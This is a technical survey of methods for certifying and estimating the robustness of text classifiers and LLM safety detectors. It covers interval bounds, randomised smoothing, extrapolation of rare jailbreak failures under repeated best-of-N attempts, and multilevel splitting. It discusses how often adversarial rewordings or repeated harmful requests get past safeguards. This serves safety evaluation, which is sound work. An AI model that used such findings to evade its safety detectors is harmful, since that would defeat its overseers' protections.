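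For each word $w$, they computed $\kappa(w)$, the share of texts whose classification changes when $w$ goes into at least one position. Their robustness measure $\rho$ is the share of all text-word pairs in which no position changes the classification. If $V$ is the vocabulary, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w)$$

The results were 90.9% for AG (news items) and 83.8% for MR (reviews). Each of 95% of the words in the vocabulary could change the classification of at least 6.5% of the news items and 12.4% of the reviews. The most effective 0.1% of words, about 30 of them, could change as many as 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews.

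$1-\rho$, which is 16.2% for MR, is the share of pairs in which the word changes the classification in at least one of about 32 positions, so it is not a failure rate. If a word and a position are drawn uniformly, the share of changed classifications is between 0.5% (16.2% divided by 32) and 16.2%. The same test runs could give the exact figure, because they already include every version.

The bigger problem is that most of these texts aren't admissible. Replacing "good" with "terrible" should change the classification of a review, and Xu and colleagues say their count ignores meaning and fluency. They had people check the output of an attack that uses the most effective words and selects for similarity and fluency. The original label still applied to 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews. Those percentages don't apply to the full count, which had no such selection.

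Xu and colleagues also built a faster search, which uses the model's gradients to estimate which substitutions are most likely to work and stops after a run of failures. It can miss successful changes, but every one it reports is real, so it gives an upper bound on $\rho$. For what appear to be the same two classifiers, the bounds were 91.5% and 86.4%, so the search missed roughly 7% of the successful pairs on AG and 16% on MR.

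These figures come from texts on which the classifiers were trained, and even an exact count holds only for the texts it includes. On unseen reviews, $\rho$ was 77.2% by the faster search, compared with 86.4% on the training reviews. After Xu and colleagues trained the MR classifier on altered texts, $\rho$ rose to 99.8% on the training texts but only to 83.1% on unseen ones.

### Boxes around words

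Interval bound propagation covers all combinations of substitutions in one calculation. It replaces each number the model computes with an interval that is certain to contain it, whichever words are chosen. Jia and colleagues adapted the method from image classifiers to text.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a text has one word, "film", and the model represents each word by two numbers $(x_1, x_2)$. The first layer computes

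$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2 + 1)$$

and the score is $s = h_2 - h_1$, where zero or more means failure. To cover a substitution set, take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among its words. These limits define a box that contains all the word vectors, along with many points that are not words.

| Input | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
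| film | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| flick | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| movie | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Box around film and flick | 2 | 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 | −3 to −1 |
| Box around all three | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | −4 to 0 |

For the set of "film" and "flick", the score can't exceed −1, which proves that the model never fails on it. Adding "movie" raises the upper bound to 0, which is too high to prove this for the larger set, although the model is right on all three words. The bound of 0 combines the largest $h_2$ with the smallest $h_1$, but no single input can produce both, because the largest $h_2$ needs $x_1 = 2$ and the smallest $h_1$ needs $x_1 = 1$. The bound includes this impossible combination because the calculation lets $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary independently.

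In general, a layer first computes weighted sums $a \cdot x + b$. If the inputs lie between $\ell$ and $u$, each sum lies within

$$a \cdot \frac{\ell + u}{2} + b \;\pm\; |a| \cdot \frac{u - \ell}{2}$$

where $|a|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Functions such as $\max(0, \cdot)$ never decrease, so one applies them to both ends of the interval. Jia and colleagues worked out similar rules for multiplication and softmax.

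The error from treating the numbers as independent grows with each layer. For example, suppose a layer turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Two such layers in a row return the original numbers, but if the two intervals start out equally wide, each layer makes them $\sqrt{2}$ times wider. After 20 layers, the output equals the input, but the calculated intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Bounds this loose are useless for proving that a model is robust, even if it is.

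The method is fast because each extra word adds one box instead of multiplying the number of texts. Computing certificates for 1,000 long film reviews took five seconds in total, even though the median review has $10^{31}$ rewordings. An attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

However, the certificates were useful only for models that Jia and colleagues had trained to keep the intervals narrow. The next table shows results on IMDB for a convolutional network (CNN), which processes a text in short overlapping pieces, and an LSTM, which processes it word by word. The true share of reviews that a model classifies correctly under every rewording lies between the values in the last two columns.

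| Model | Training | Right despite the attack | Proven right on every rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN | With random rewordings added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN | To narrow the intervals | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | To narrow the intervals | 64.7% | 63.0% |

For the model trained with random rewordings, the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. For the CNN trained on intervals, it is known to within a percentage point, but the training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The method can therefore help build a model whose robustness can be proved, but it reveals little about an existing model. When a proof fails, the failure rate of that text could be zero or very high.

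La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, instead looked for the distance from a text to the nearest point in the space of word vectors where the classification changes. Computing this maximal safe radius exactly is NP-hard, so they bounded it from both sides. The lower bound comes from a refinement of interval bounds that encloses each layer's output between straight lines, which gives a radius within which the classification cannot change. The distance to any altered text that changes the classification is an upper bound. For some long film reviews, the proven radius was larger than the space of word vectors, so replacing any single word with any other could not change the classification. These results are for small CNNs and a simple word representation that mainly captures positive or negative tone. A small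 safe radius doesn't imply a high failure rate, because there may be no real word near the point where the classification changes.

### Voting over random substitutions

Interval bounds are hard to use on a model as deep as BERT. Ye and colleagues instead use randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier around the model without looking inside it. Their method, SAFER, makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the original model on each, and returns the most common answer.

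For each copy, SAFER replaces every word with one drawn from that word's noise set, the group of up to $K$ chained synonyms described earlier. This set is separate from the substitution set, which defines the replacements an adversary may make. If an adversary replaces "film" with "movie", the copies of the altered text draw from the noise set of "movie" rather than "film". The adversary can affect the vote only to the extent that these two noise sets differ.

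Suppose the two sets are equally large and share 95% of their words. Then 95% of the draws at that position could equally have come from either text, and only the other 5% can change the vote. If the adversary replaces $R$ words, and $q_i$ is the smallest overlap that any allowed substitution at position $i$ could produce, then no answer's share of the vote can move by more than

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{R} q_i$$

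where the product uses the $R$ positions with the smallest overlaps. In the worst case the winner loses this much and the runner-up gains it, so the result is safe if the winner leads by more than $2q_X$. With five changed words and an overlap of 95% at each, $q_X$ is 0.226 and the winner has to lead by 45 percentage points. Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve this bound from the vote shares alone.

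The exact vote shares are unknown, so SAFER estimates them from 5,000 copies. To keep the risk of a false certificate at 1% for each text, Hoeffding's inequality adds 4.6 percentage points to the required lead in a task with two answers. In the example, the winning answer needs about 75% of the vote.

With 100 replaceable words and the same 95% overlap, $q_X$ would be 0.994 and no lead would be large enough. Yet Ye and colleagues certified long reviews in which every word could change. This is possible because many words belong to small groups of linked synonyms. If a group has at most $K$ words, all its members have the same noise set, and swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. A larger $K$ makes this more common but brings in less similar words:

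| Size of noise set $K$ | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

These results are for a CNN on IMDB, where Jia and colleagues' method certified 79.7%. With BERT as the underlying model, SAFER certified 87.4%, whereas the attack TextFooler reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%.

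The 87.4% applies only to the voting classifier, and BERT itself is as easy to fool as before. In the example above, BERT could be wrong on 25% of the random copies while the vote is certified to have a failure rate of zero across all allowed rewordings. Anyone who wants the certificate's guarantee has to deploy the vote, which takes many model runs per answer.

Even then, the certificate applies to the exact vote, which would take infinitely many copies to compute. An adversary might reduce the correct answer's exact share to just over half. A system that votes with a few hundred copies would then return the wrong answer nearly half the time.

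### A million draws per prompt

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to large language models used as safety detectors, which judge whether a prompt is harmful. For 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, they asked how many tokens an adversary could replace before the smoothed detector might miss the harm.

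In one version of the method, each token of a noisy copy has a probability $\beta$ of being hidden behind a mask. Suppose an adversary replaces $d$ tokens. If the masks happen to cover all $d$ positions, the noisy copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. This has probability $\beta^d$, and in the worst case the detector misses the harm in every other copy. If the detector flags a share $p_A$ of the copies of the original prompt, the share after the attack is therefore at least

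$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

Chen and colleagues count the prompt as detected if the share stays at or above a threshold of 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, that leads to these requirements:

| Tokens replaced | Share of copies the detector must flag | Misses allowed per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0046% | 99,954 |
| 2 | 99.0046% | 9,954 |
| 3 | 99.9046% | 954 |
| 4 | 99.9946% | 54 |
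| 5 | Impossible | – |

The study needed a million copies of each prompt because the requirements are strict. It replaced $p_A$ with the lower end of a one-sided 99% Clopper-Pearson interval, and with 10,000 copies that bound would be too low to certify four tokens even if every copy succeeded. Reducing the sample to 10,000 copies lowered the average certified number from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens.

With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certificate was 2.00 tokens with masks and 2.02 with random replacement tokens. For the smaller open model Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.82 and 1.54. These numbers are small, but much larger certificates would require the detector to flag harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens had to be removed from each request before it stopped being harmful, and concluded that the average request stays harmful under at most 2.12 changes.

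Another test was meant to resemble attacks that append text to a request. It kept the first ten tokens fixed and applied the noise, now with $\beta = 0.25$, to the rest of the request and some added padding. Llama-3-8B's average rose to 6.57 tokens with masks and 6.41 with random replacements. These averages count replacements within the noised region, so they don't show that the detector withstands six tokens of added text.

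The low threshold makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. If the guarantee is only that one copy in 22,000 will raise the alarm, a working system needs about 65,000 copies of a prompt to guarantee a 95% chance of at least one alarm. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six of their configurations with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, the average certified number fell to zero. For the masks, this follows from the formula, because with $\beta = 0.1$ and one replaced token, the guaranteed share can't exceed 0.1 even before the allowance for sampling error.

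The 99% confidence again applies to each prompt separately, not to all 50 at once. The certificates don't cover inserted or deleted tokens, and they apply only to the detector's classification of a prompt. Chen and colleagues describe how one could certify a language model's responses the same way, but they expect useful guarantees to be hard to obtain.

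## Extrapolating from common outcomes to rare ones

If 1,000 rewordings produce no failure, direct sampling can't bound the failure rate below about 0.3%, but the scores of those rewordings still show how close the model came to failing. Extrapolation fits a curve to the scores and extends it past the highest observed score to the threshold where failures begin. This can produce an estimate of a failure rate such as one in a million from only 1,000 rewordings. The estimate is right only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the observed scores, which the 1,000 rewordings can't guarantee.

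The methods below differ in what they fit. One uses the model's confidence, two use the failure probabilities of individual queries, and another uses the failure rates of a series of altered models. (Wu and Hilton also extrapolate from a model's internal activations.)

### A normal curve for each sentence

RoMA fits a normal distribution. Its inventors built it for image classifiers, and Levy and colleagues adapted it to text. In the newest version of their work, retitled *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2026), they propose using RoMA to monitor models already in use.

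For each sentence, RoMA generates up to 1,000 variants and, for each one, records the model's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. With two possible answers, the model fails when its confidence in the wrong one exceeds 0.5.

Next, the Anderson-Darling test checks whether the recorded confidences could plausibly have come from a normal distribution. It compares the sorted values with the ones a normal distribution would produce, and gives extra weight to both ends. If the values fail the test, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale:

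$$y^{(\lambda)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{y^{\lambda}-1}{\lambda} & \lambda \neq 0 \\[2mm] \ln y & \lambda = 0 \end{cases}$$

The software picks the $\lambda$ that brings the values closest to normal, and the threshold goes through the same transformation. If the values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the threshold is $t$, the estimated failure rate is the area under the curve beyond it:

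$$\hat p = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable is less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. If the confidences average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold of 0.5 is three standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is 1 in 741.

Levy and colleagues tried this on 1,821 sentences from film reviews, with two versions of BERT saved at different points in training. The confidences were normally distributed for 81.6% of sentences with the better version and 75.1% with the final one, and the formula has no justification for the rest. The two versions' average robustness was 97.18% and 96.60%, so their average failure rates were about 2.8% and 3.4%.

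For typing errors, tested on 500 sentences with 500 misspelled variants each, the confidences failed the normality test even after the Box-Cox transformation. The estimated robustness was still close to the exact figure, which came from testing every one-letter error in all 1,821 sentences. The estimate was 94.44% against an exact 94.61% for the better version, and 93.94% against 93.84% for the final one. Levy and colleagues suggest that RoMA may be informative even without normality. That could be true for common failures, but the agreement is no evidence about rare ones, because 250,000 variants are enough to measure a failure rate of 5% by counting.

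The other check compared RoMA with an exact counting algorithm on small artificial networks that don't process text:

| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Time for exact count | Time for RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | 2,636 s | 467 s |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | 794 s | 487 s |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | 3,696 s | 486 s |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | 374 s | 458 s |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | 211 s | 466 s |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | 3,561 s | 444 s |

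The paper's claim of accuracy within 1% refers to percentage points. An error of one point is tolerable when the true rate is 50%, but it is 10,000 times as large as a true rate of one in a million. The lowest rate in the table is above 10%, which can be measured without extrapolation. RoMA also estimated rates of 0.8% to 2.8% for networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but the exact count had not finished after 24 hours, so there was no true value to compare them with.

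### The same centre and a different tail

How much could the choice of curve matter? Suppose the scores of a review's rewordings average −2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Failure begins at zero, which is five standard deviations above the mean. The logistic distribution and Student's t distribution (here with five degrees of freedom) are also symmetric and bell-shaped, and one can scale both to have exactly this mean and standard deviation. The table shows how often each curve exceeds a given distance above the mean:

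| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Logistic | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 39 | 1 in 41 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 232 | 1 in 171 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 1,416 | 1 in 560 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 8,683 | 1 in 1,506 |

The three curves nearly agree at two standard deviations. At five, the normal curve gives a failure rate of one in 3.5 million, which is 400 times lower than the logistic and 2,300 times lower than Student's t. Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes no particular curve, puts the rate for this review at no more than 4%. The difference between that limit and the normal curve's estimate comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

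One argument for the normal curve is that if each changed word moves the score by a small amount, independently of the others, the total of many such movements is roughly normal. However, this approximation is least accurate far from the centre, and a rewording with five changed words adds up only five movements.

Passing a normality test doesn't show that the estimate is right either. With 1,000 scores, the Anderson-Darling test would probably detect a curve as different as the two in the table, but it can't detect a group of texts that is missing from the sample. Suppose one rewording in 10,000 contains a word that the model misinterprets badly enough to fail, and the scores of all the others are perfectly normal. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none of these rewordings. The scores then look normal, and the estimated failure rate is one in 3.5 million, about 350 times too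 low. Text is especially prone to this problem because a single word can change a score abruptly.

### Forecasts from the ten largest scores

If the centre of a distribution is a poor guide to its tail, it makes sense to fit the curve only to the highest scores. Jones and colleagues do this with $p_i$, the probability that query $i$ produces a particular bad response. From a small set of queries, they forecast how large the highest $p_i$ will be in a much bigger set. They first convert each probability to a score, which rises as the probability rises:

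$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$$

Extreme value theory describes the largest of many independent draws. For a wide range of distributions, the largest draw approaches one of three shapes as the number of draws grows. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, with a location $\mu$ and a scale $\beta$. In its upper tail, the probability of exceeding a high score $\psi$ is

$$S(\psi) = 1-\exp\!\big(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\big) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

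The approximation works because $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$ is almost equal to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Taking logarithms turns the tail into a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx -\frac{\psi}{\beta}+\frac{\mu}{\beta}$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the highest probability among $n$ queries, they read off the score that one query in $n$ exceeds and convert it back to a probability.

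For example, suppose one query in 100 has a $p_i$ above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a $p_i$ above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to −2.67 and then −1.78. The forecast for the highest $p_i$ is therefore 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000. If the second value had been $10^{-3}$ instead, the exponent would halve each time, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18%. A line through ten points depends less on any single query than a line through two, but Jones and colleagues still list sensitivity to the particular evaluation set as a limitation.

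The tests used requests for dangerous information, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 topics. From small sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, the method forecast the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, $p_i$ was the probability of one specific sentence, which is easy to compute from the logits but excludes every other wording of the same information.

As a comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the $\psi$ scores, which is RoMA's assumption applied to a different score. Both curves used the same queries. The table shows by what factor the forecasts missed on average, on a logarithmic scale:

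| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest $p_i$ in the larger set | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries with $p_i$ above a set threshold | 6 | 4,500 |

The second row covers thresholds of 10% to 90%, but only cases where the share of queries above the threshold was less than one divided by the size of the small set. The normal curve does so badly there because its tail falls so steeply that a slight underestimate of the highest scores leads to a large underestimate of the share of queries above a fixed score. It also made the more dangerous error, forecasting too low, more often. Its forecasts of the highest $p_i$ were below the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

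The line is clearly better, but its typical miss, a factor of 47, is still large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

The method did better in a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. It predicted 75% of the cases in which a query in the larger set had a $p_i$ above 50% but none in the small set did.

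None of the tests extrapolated beyond three orders of magnitude, because the larger sets had to be small enough to measure. A forecast for a billion queries would extend the line much further. The line may also bend, since two shapes besides the Gumbel are possible in theory. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the regular way a model's errors fall during training, which is a reasonable motivation but doesn't prove that the Gumbel is the right shape.

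*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses the method's error when it uses a fixed number of top scores, and finds that the forecast is usually too high, which is the safer mistake and fits the 34% figure. The forecast can be too low when the small set misses a rare kind of query on which the model often fails. If one query in 5,000 is of that kind, a set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about 20. A newer version, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), fine-tunes models to make their failures easier to forecast. That could improve the fit for kinds of failure the developers have seen, but the fit still can't include kinds that are absent from the data.

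### Failures over repeated attempts

A related question is how many requests will fail at least once if someone keeps trying. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model called SABER to estimate this. Each attempt draws a new variation of a harmful request and a new response, and a judge program decides whether the response counts as a failure. In this model, request $i$ has the same failure probability $\theta_i$ on every attempt.

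SABER assumes that the $\theta_i$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of requests with no failure in $N$ attempts is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^N\big] = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

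where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The power law has a simple explanation. After $N$ attempts, most of the requests that haven't failed are those with $\theta_i$ below roughly $1/N$, and near zero the beta distribution gives these a share proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. SABER's forecast therefore depends on the requests least likely to fail, while the forecasts of Jones and colleagues depend on the queries most likely to fail.

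To fit the model, one makes $n$ attempts at each request and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ under which the observed numbers of failures are most probable. The version that usually worked best starts from the share $A_n$ of requests that failed within those $n$ attempts:

$$\hat A_N = 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

If 70% of requests failed within 100 attempts and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast is 88% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 10,000.

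Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests, using three ways of varying them, two models and two judges. They recorded 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values, then used only 100 attempts per request to forecast the share of requests that would fail within 1,000. Across the 12 combinations, the forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed share of failures as its true $\theta_i$, missed by 12.04 points. Its estimate is zero for any request with no failures in 100 attempts, so it underestimates how many requests will fail over more attempts.

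Spreading the attempts over many requests improves the estimates. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise with ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. In the real data, cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points, even with 100 attempts at each.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the beta distribution fits the observed failures, and nine of the 12 combinations passed. The researchers attribute the other three results to borderline test scores or to too many requests with a $\theta_i$ near 0 or 1. Failing the test does not reliably indicate a large forecast error, though. The two combinations that clearly failed had errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 percentage points. The largest error, a forecast of 82.5% when the true share was 88.6%, came from the combination that narrowly failed.

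An excess of requests with failure probabilities near zero is the more serious problem for long forecasts. Suppose 10% of requests can never fail, and the fit again gives 70% at 100 attempts and an $\hat\alpha$ of 0.4. The forecast of 88% for 1,000 attempts could still be right, but the forecast for a million attempts is 99.2%, and the true share can't exceed 90%. A test that extends the number of attempts only tenfold might not reveal the mistake. The true shares in the main test were also all between 72% and 100%, so the test shows that SABER can forecast how common failures build up, but not how well it would do when only a few requests in a million ever fail.

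### A path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, make failures common by changing the model. They use a second version of it that rarely refuses harmful requests, and mix the two models' logits at every token:

$$z^{(w)} = w\,z^{\text{original}} + (1-w)\,z^{\text{altered}}$$

At $w = 0$ this is the altered model and at $w = 1$ it is the original. They then sample full responses (rollouts) from the mixture. They found that when the mixture complies with a request in fewer than half of its rollouts, the logarithm of the compliance rate is roughly a straight line in $w$:

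$$\log_{10} P(w) \approx a + b\,w$$

The procedure starts at $w = 0.95$ and lowers $w$ in steps of 0.05, with ten rollouts at each step, until the mixture complies at least half the time. It then raises $w$ again, with 13 to 100 rollouts per step, and stops when no rollout complies. It fits a line through the measured rates and extends it to $w = 1$.

If the mixture complies in 40% of rollouts at $w = 0.4$ and 4% at $w = 0.6$, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in $w$, and the forecast for the original model, at $w = 1$, is 1 in 2,500. With 100 rollouts per step, the measurements would probably stop around $w = 0.7$, where the rate is 1.3%. If the log of the rate fell twice as steeply after that point, the true rate would be about 1 in 79,000, which is 32 times lower than the forecast.

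Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on one small open model, Qwen 3 4B. From 200 harmful requests, they kept those with which the model never complied in 100 rollouts. They measured how well the forecasts distinguished requests that produced at least one compliant response in 100,000 rollouts from those that produced none. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts. It also outperformed importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

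However, this only tests ranking. If every forecast were 100 times too high, the order of the requests and the result would be the same. The post includes plots comparing individual forecasts with measured rates for several requests, but its main reported saving, a factor of 30, is for sorting requests into two groups, not for measuring a failure rate to a given accuracy.

The rollouts in this test all used fixed requests, so only the responses varied randomly. Pernice and Aranguri point out that the same procedure works for any pass-or-fail check. One could therefore draw a new rewording for each rollout and extrapolate the failure rate over rewordings. Pernice and Aranguri describe the straight line as an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings, and it is unknown whether it would hold with rewordings.

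A commenter on the post pointed out that the two models may also fail in different ways. Suppose the failure is insulting the user. The altered model often uses the word "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon", while the original uses "numbskull" once in a million responses and "buffoon" once in 100,000. As the mixture moves towards the altered model, "numbskull" becomes common but "buffoon" doesn't. Extrapolating the line back to the original model then gives the rate for "numbskull", one in a million, but the original model's true rate of insults is 11 times higher.

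## Multilevel splitting over perturbed texts

Multilevel splitting produces texts with scores that nobody has observed, whereas extrapolation relies on an assumption about those scores. It keeps the sampled texts that came closest to making the model fail, changes them slightly to get similar texts, keeps the closest of those, and repeats these steps until some texts make the model fail.

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the method to 1950s research on particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules. Engineers use a version called subset simulation to estimate how often complex systems fail. Webb and colleagues brought the method to neural networks in 2018.

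### A tiny probability as a product of larger ones

Let $s(x')$ be the score of a text, where zero or more means failure, and choose rising levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$. A text that reaches one level has also reached every lower one, so

$$P(s \geq L_k) = P(s \geq L_{k-1})\; P(s \geq L_k \mid s \geq L_{k-1})$$

Applying this to each level in turn gives the failure rate as a product:

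$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P_k, \qquad P_k = P(s \geq L_k \mid s \geq L_{k-1})$$

For example, take the review from the previous section, whose scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the scores are normally distributed, the failure rate is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. These levels each keep a tenth of the texts above the level before:

| Level | Score | Share of all texts at or above it | Factor $P_k$ |
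|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.49 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −1.07 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.76 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.51 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −0.29 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 6 | −0.10 | 1 in a million | 0.1 |
| Failure | 0 | 3 in 10 million | 0.3 |

A sample of 1,000 independent texts above one level is enough to measure a factor of 0.1 with a relative error of 9.5%. Getting 1,000 texts above level 6 is difficult, because a direct sample would need a billion texts to include that many.

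### The algorithm

Nobody knows the distribution of scores in advance, so adaptive multilevel splitting chooses the levels as it runs. The version by Webb and colleagues has four settings: the number of inputs $N$, the share to keep $\rho$, the number of moves $M$ and a floor $P_{\min}$. It works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the perturbation distribution and set the running estimate to 1.
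2. Compute the scores and rank the inputs from highest to lowest.
3. Set the level to the score at rank $\rho N$, or to zero if that score is above zero.
4. Multiply the running estimate by the share of inputs at or above the level.
5. If the running estimate is below the floor, stop and return zero. If the level is zero, stop and return the running estimate.
6. Discard the inputs below the level, then draw $N$ copies at random from the rest.
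7. Make $M$ random moves from each copy, rejecting any that would take its score below the level. Go back to step 2.

Statisticians call the $N$ inputs particles. After step 6 many of them are duplicates, and step 7 spreads them out again. The moves have to leave each particle distributed like a fresh draw from the perturbation distribution, restricted to inputs above the level. The Metropolis-Hastings method achieves this. From an input $x$, it proposes a new input $x'$ with probability $g(x' \mid x)$. If $s(x')$ is below the level, the particle stays where it is. Otherwise the particle moves with probability

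$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{D(x')\,g(x \mid x')}{D(x)\,g(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $D$ is the perturbation distribution. If all inputs are equally probable and each proposal is as likely as its reverse, the fraction is 1 and the particle moves whenever the new score is high enough.

Webb and colleagues added the floor $P_{\min}$ because the original algorithm never stops if the model never fails. A result of zero means only that the estimate fell below this floor. It comes with no stated confidence that the true rate is low, unlike the Clopper-Pearson bound from direct samples without failures.

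### What the example costs

With 1,000 particles and $\rho = 0.1$, the review above takes six levels and a last factor of 0.3. If each particle makes ten moves per level, the number of model calls is

$$1{,}000 + 6 \times 1{,}000 \times 10 = 61{,}000$$

If the particles were independent, the squared relative errors of the factors would approximately add up:

$$\sum_{k} \frac{1-P_k}{N P_k} = 6 \times \frac{0.9}{100} + \frac{0.7}{300} \approx 0.056$$

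The square root gives a relative error of 24%. Direct sampling needs about 59 million calls for the same precision, nearly 1,000 times as many.

The saving depends on how rare failures are. The table uses the same settings and again assumes independent particles:

| Failure rate | Calls with splitting | Relative error | Calls with direct sampling for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21,000 | 16% | 37,000 |
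| 1 in a million | 51,000 | 23% | 18.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 81,000 | 28% | 12 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 111,000 | 33% | 9 trillion |

Splitting is hardly worth using when the failure rate is one in 1,000. At lower rates, the compute it needs grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the rate, while the compute needed for direct sampling grows with the inverse itself.

Splitting also doesn't assume a shape for the tail. If the review's scores followed the logistic curve instead of the normal one, the first level would be almost the same, but the particles would reach zero after only three levels. With exact sampling, the estimate would be close to the true rate of 1 in 8,683, whereas a fitted normal curve would still give 1 in 3.5 million.

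### What theory guarantees

The strongest results are for an idealised version of the algorithm. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) assumes that one can draw new, independent particles above any level, and that scores vary continuously, so no two particles tie. The estimate is then unbiased for any number of particles, however many are replaced at each step.

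They also find that replacing only the lowest particle at each step is the most efficient choice when the population is large. Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, gives the relative error of that version:

$$\sqrt{p^{-1/N}-1} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}$$

For the review, the error is 12% with 1,000 particles, about half that of the example. The run makes about 15,000 replacements with ten moves each, which takes around 151,000 calls. Halving the example's error by using four times as many particles would take 244,000 calls.

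*Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2015) proves that the estimates from repeated runs approach a normal distribution as the number of particles grows, which justifies the usual confidence intervals.

In practice, programs can't draw independent particles above a level, so they use moves instead. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset note that Metropolis-Hastings moves introduce bias and make the particles depend on each other, and both effects vanish only as the number of moves goes to infinity. Cérou and Guyader analyse an algorithm with such moves and prove that its estimate converges to the true probability as the number of particles grows, and that adaptive levels are eventually as precise as the best fixed ones.

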